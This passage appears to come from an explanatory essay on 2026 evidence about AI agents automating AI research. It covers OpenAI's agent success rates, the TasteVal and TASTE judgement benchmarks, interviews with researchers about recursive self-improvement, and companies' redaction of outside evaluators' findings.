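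A second report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed on 18 November. It estimates how often agents that were given a task by a researcher finished it without anyone stepping in.

| Time a person would need | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The mix of tasks changed over these months, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Suppose agents succeeded at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones throughout. If the share of easy tasks rose from 26% to 72%, the overall success rate would rise from 23% to 46% even if the agents had not improved. A shift that large seems unlikely, particularly because OpenAI had found in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level work. Better agents probably explain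 much of the rise.

Success also varied greatly by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of tasks in writing the code that serves models to users. As long as such gaps remain, the tasks that agents do badly take up a growing share of people's time and limit the overall speed-up.

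By October, agents worked 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, eleven times as much as before. The Rundown AI points out that this figure measures activity and is little guide to quality. Researchers complained of "AI slop" and criticised the agents' judgement. Even so, the median respondent in a survey of 101 people would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

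The reports also contain a little direct evidence for recursion. Interviewees said that people came up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped produce key insights for the pretraining of the later GPT-6.2 Astra. An OpenAI system had thus contributed ideas as well as code to a successor. Showing that each model contributes more than the last would require many more such cases and some measure of their value.

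### Choosing experiments and judging proposals

In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested AI's judgement about what is worth trying, using eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and Opus drew the conclusions, so being a better programmer gave the model no advantage. Jaffe and Sherburn compared its work with the best attempt at each task among 24 experts they had recruited.

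On the eight tasks, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best expert attempts, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The result matters for the compute bottleneck because a laboratory that chooses its experiments better can learn more from the same chips. But eight tasks are a small sample, and the experts were new to the problems, whereas a laboratory's own researchers may have worked on theirs for years.

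 Jaffe and Sherburn had also chosen the research questions in advance, so the test doesn't cover deciding which questions to ask.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) comes closer to measuring that skill. It has models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

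Models that excel at many other tasks showed no clear skill at this one. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even the best score was barely distinguishable from guessing. The results therefore don't show that newer models have worse judgement.

In TasteVal the model gets the results of each experiment before it designs the next, while in TASTE it must predict an expert's opinion without running any experiments. AI might therefore speed up research towards a measurable goal well before it can be trusted to choose the goal.

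### What researchers expected

Many AI researchers had expected this division. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, out of 182 invited. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, and nine were academics. The other five came from elsewhere in industry and from nonprofits. The interviewers asked whether AI would automate AI research, what might hold it back, whether companies would release such systems, and what governments should do.

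Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between coming up with good ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with them to be harder to automate. Two thought that producing ideas would be easy and that telling good ones from bad would be the hard part. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

Only two researchers clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, and 20 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed more about how recursive improvement could happen. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path of gradual improvements, while academics more often expected to need new breakthroughs. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections fail first-hand. Sceptics replied that companies depend on investors and have reasons to exaggerate.

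The sample can't show what AI researchers in general believe, because participants weren't randomly selected and most of those invited did not take part. The interviews also predate all the 2026 measurements. They are most useful for the reasons participants gave, and the participants' emphasis on judgement and computing power has held up well.

### What the companies keep back

Half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep research-capable models to themselves, which would make progress harder to measure from outside. METR's experience shows that access alone doesn't solve this problem. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up.

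Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the missing material. Outsiders would need both to estimate returns to research. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

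Chan and colleagues' projection for full automation depends on similar figures. OpenAI has said the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Counts of agents, tasks and lines of code would not be enough, because all of these can rise while the pace of progress stays the same.

A laboratory could learn more from an experiment like the fixed-improver tests on coding agents. It would give half its teams its newest model and the other half last year's, with equal staff and computing power, and compare how much each group improved the next model. Repeating this with every generation would show whether the advantage of a newer model was shrinking, holding steady or growing. The results would also replace the staff surveys that Cunningham and colleagues had to rely on to estimate how strongly capability affects research. The experiment would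 put the laboratory at a disadvantage, since half its teams would have to work with an outdated model while rivals used their best.
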